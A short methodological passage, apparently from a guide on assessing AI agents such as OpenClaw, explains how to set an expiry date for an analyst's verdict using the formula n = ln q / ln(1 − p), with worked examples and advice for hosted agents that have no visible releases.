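A verdict also needs an expiry date in case nobody notices a relevant change. If each release has a probability *p* of making the verdict false, and the analyst wants at least a probability *q* that it still holds, it should expire after

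*n* = ln *q* / ln(1 − *p*)

releases, rounded down. With a 2% risk per release and a target of 80%, *n* is 11. That is about five weeks at OpenClaw's pace in September and October, or 11 weeks at the slower pace in November. If the verdict depends on five statements, each with its own 2% risk, *n* falls to 2, which is about a week at the faster pace.

A hosted agent may have no visible releases to count, so the analyst has to choose a calendar date when the verdict expires. A month is a reasonable starting point if the vendor doesn't announce its changes. After that date, readers should treat the verdict as unchecked but not necessarily wrong. Whoever renews it can start with the saved table and recheck the rows whose sources have changed.
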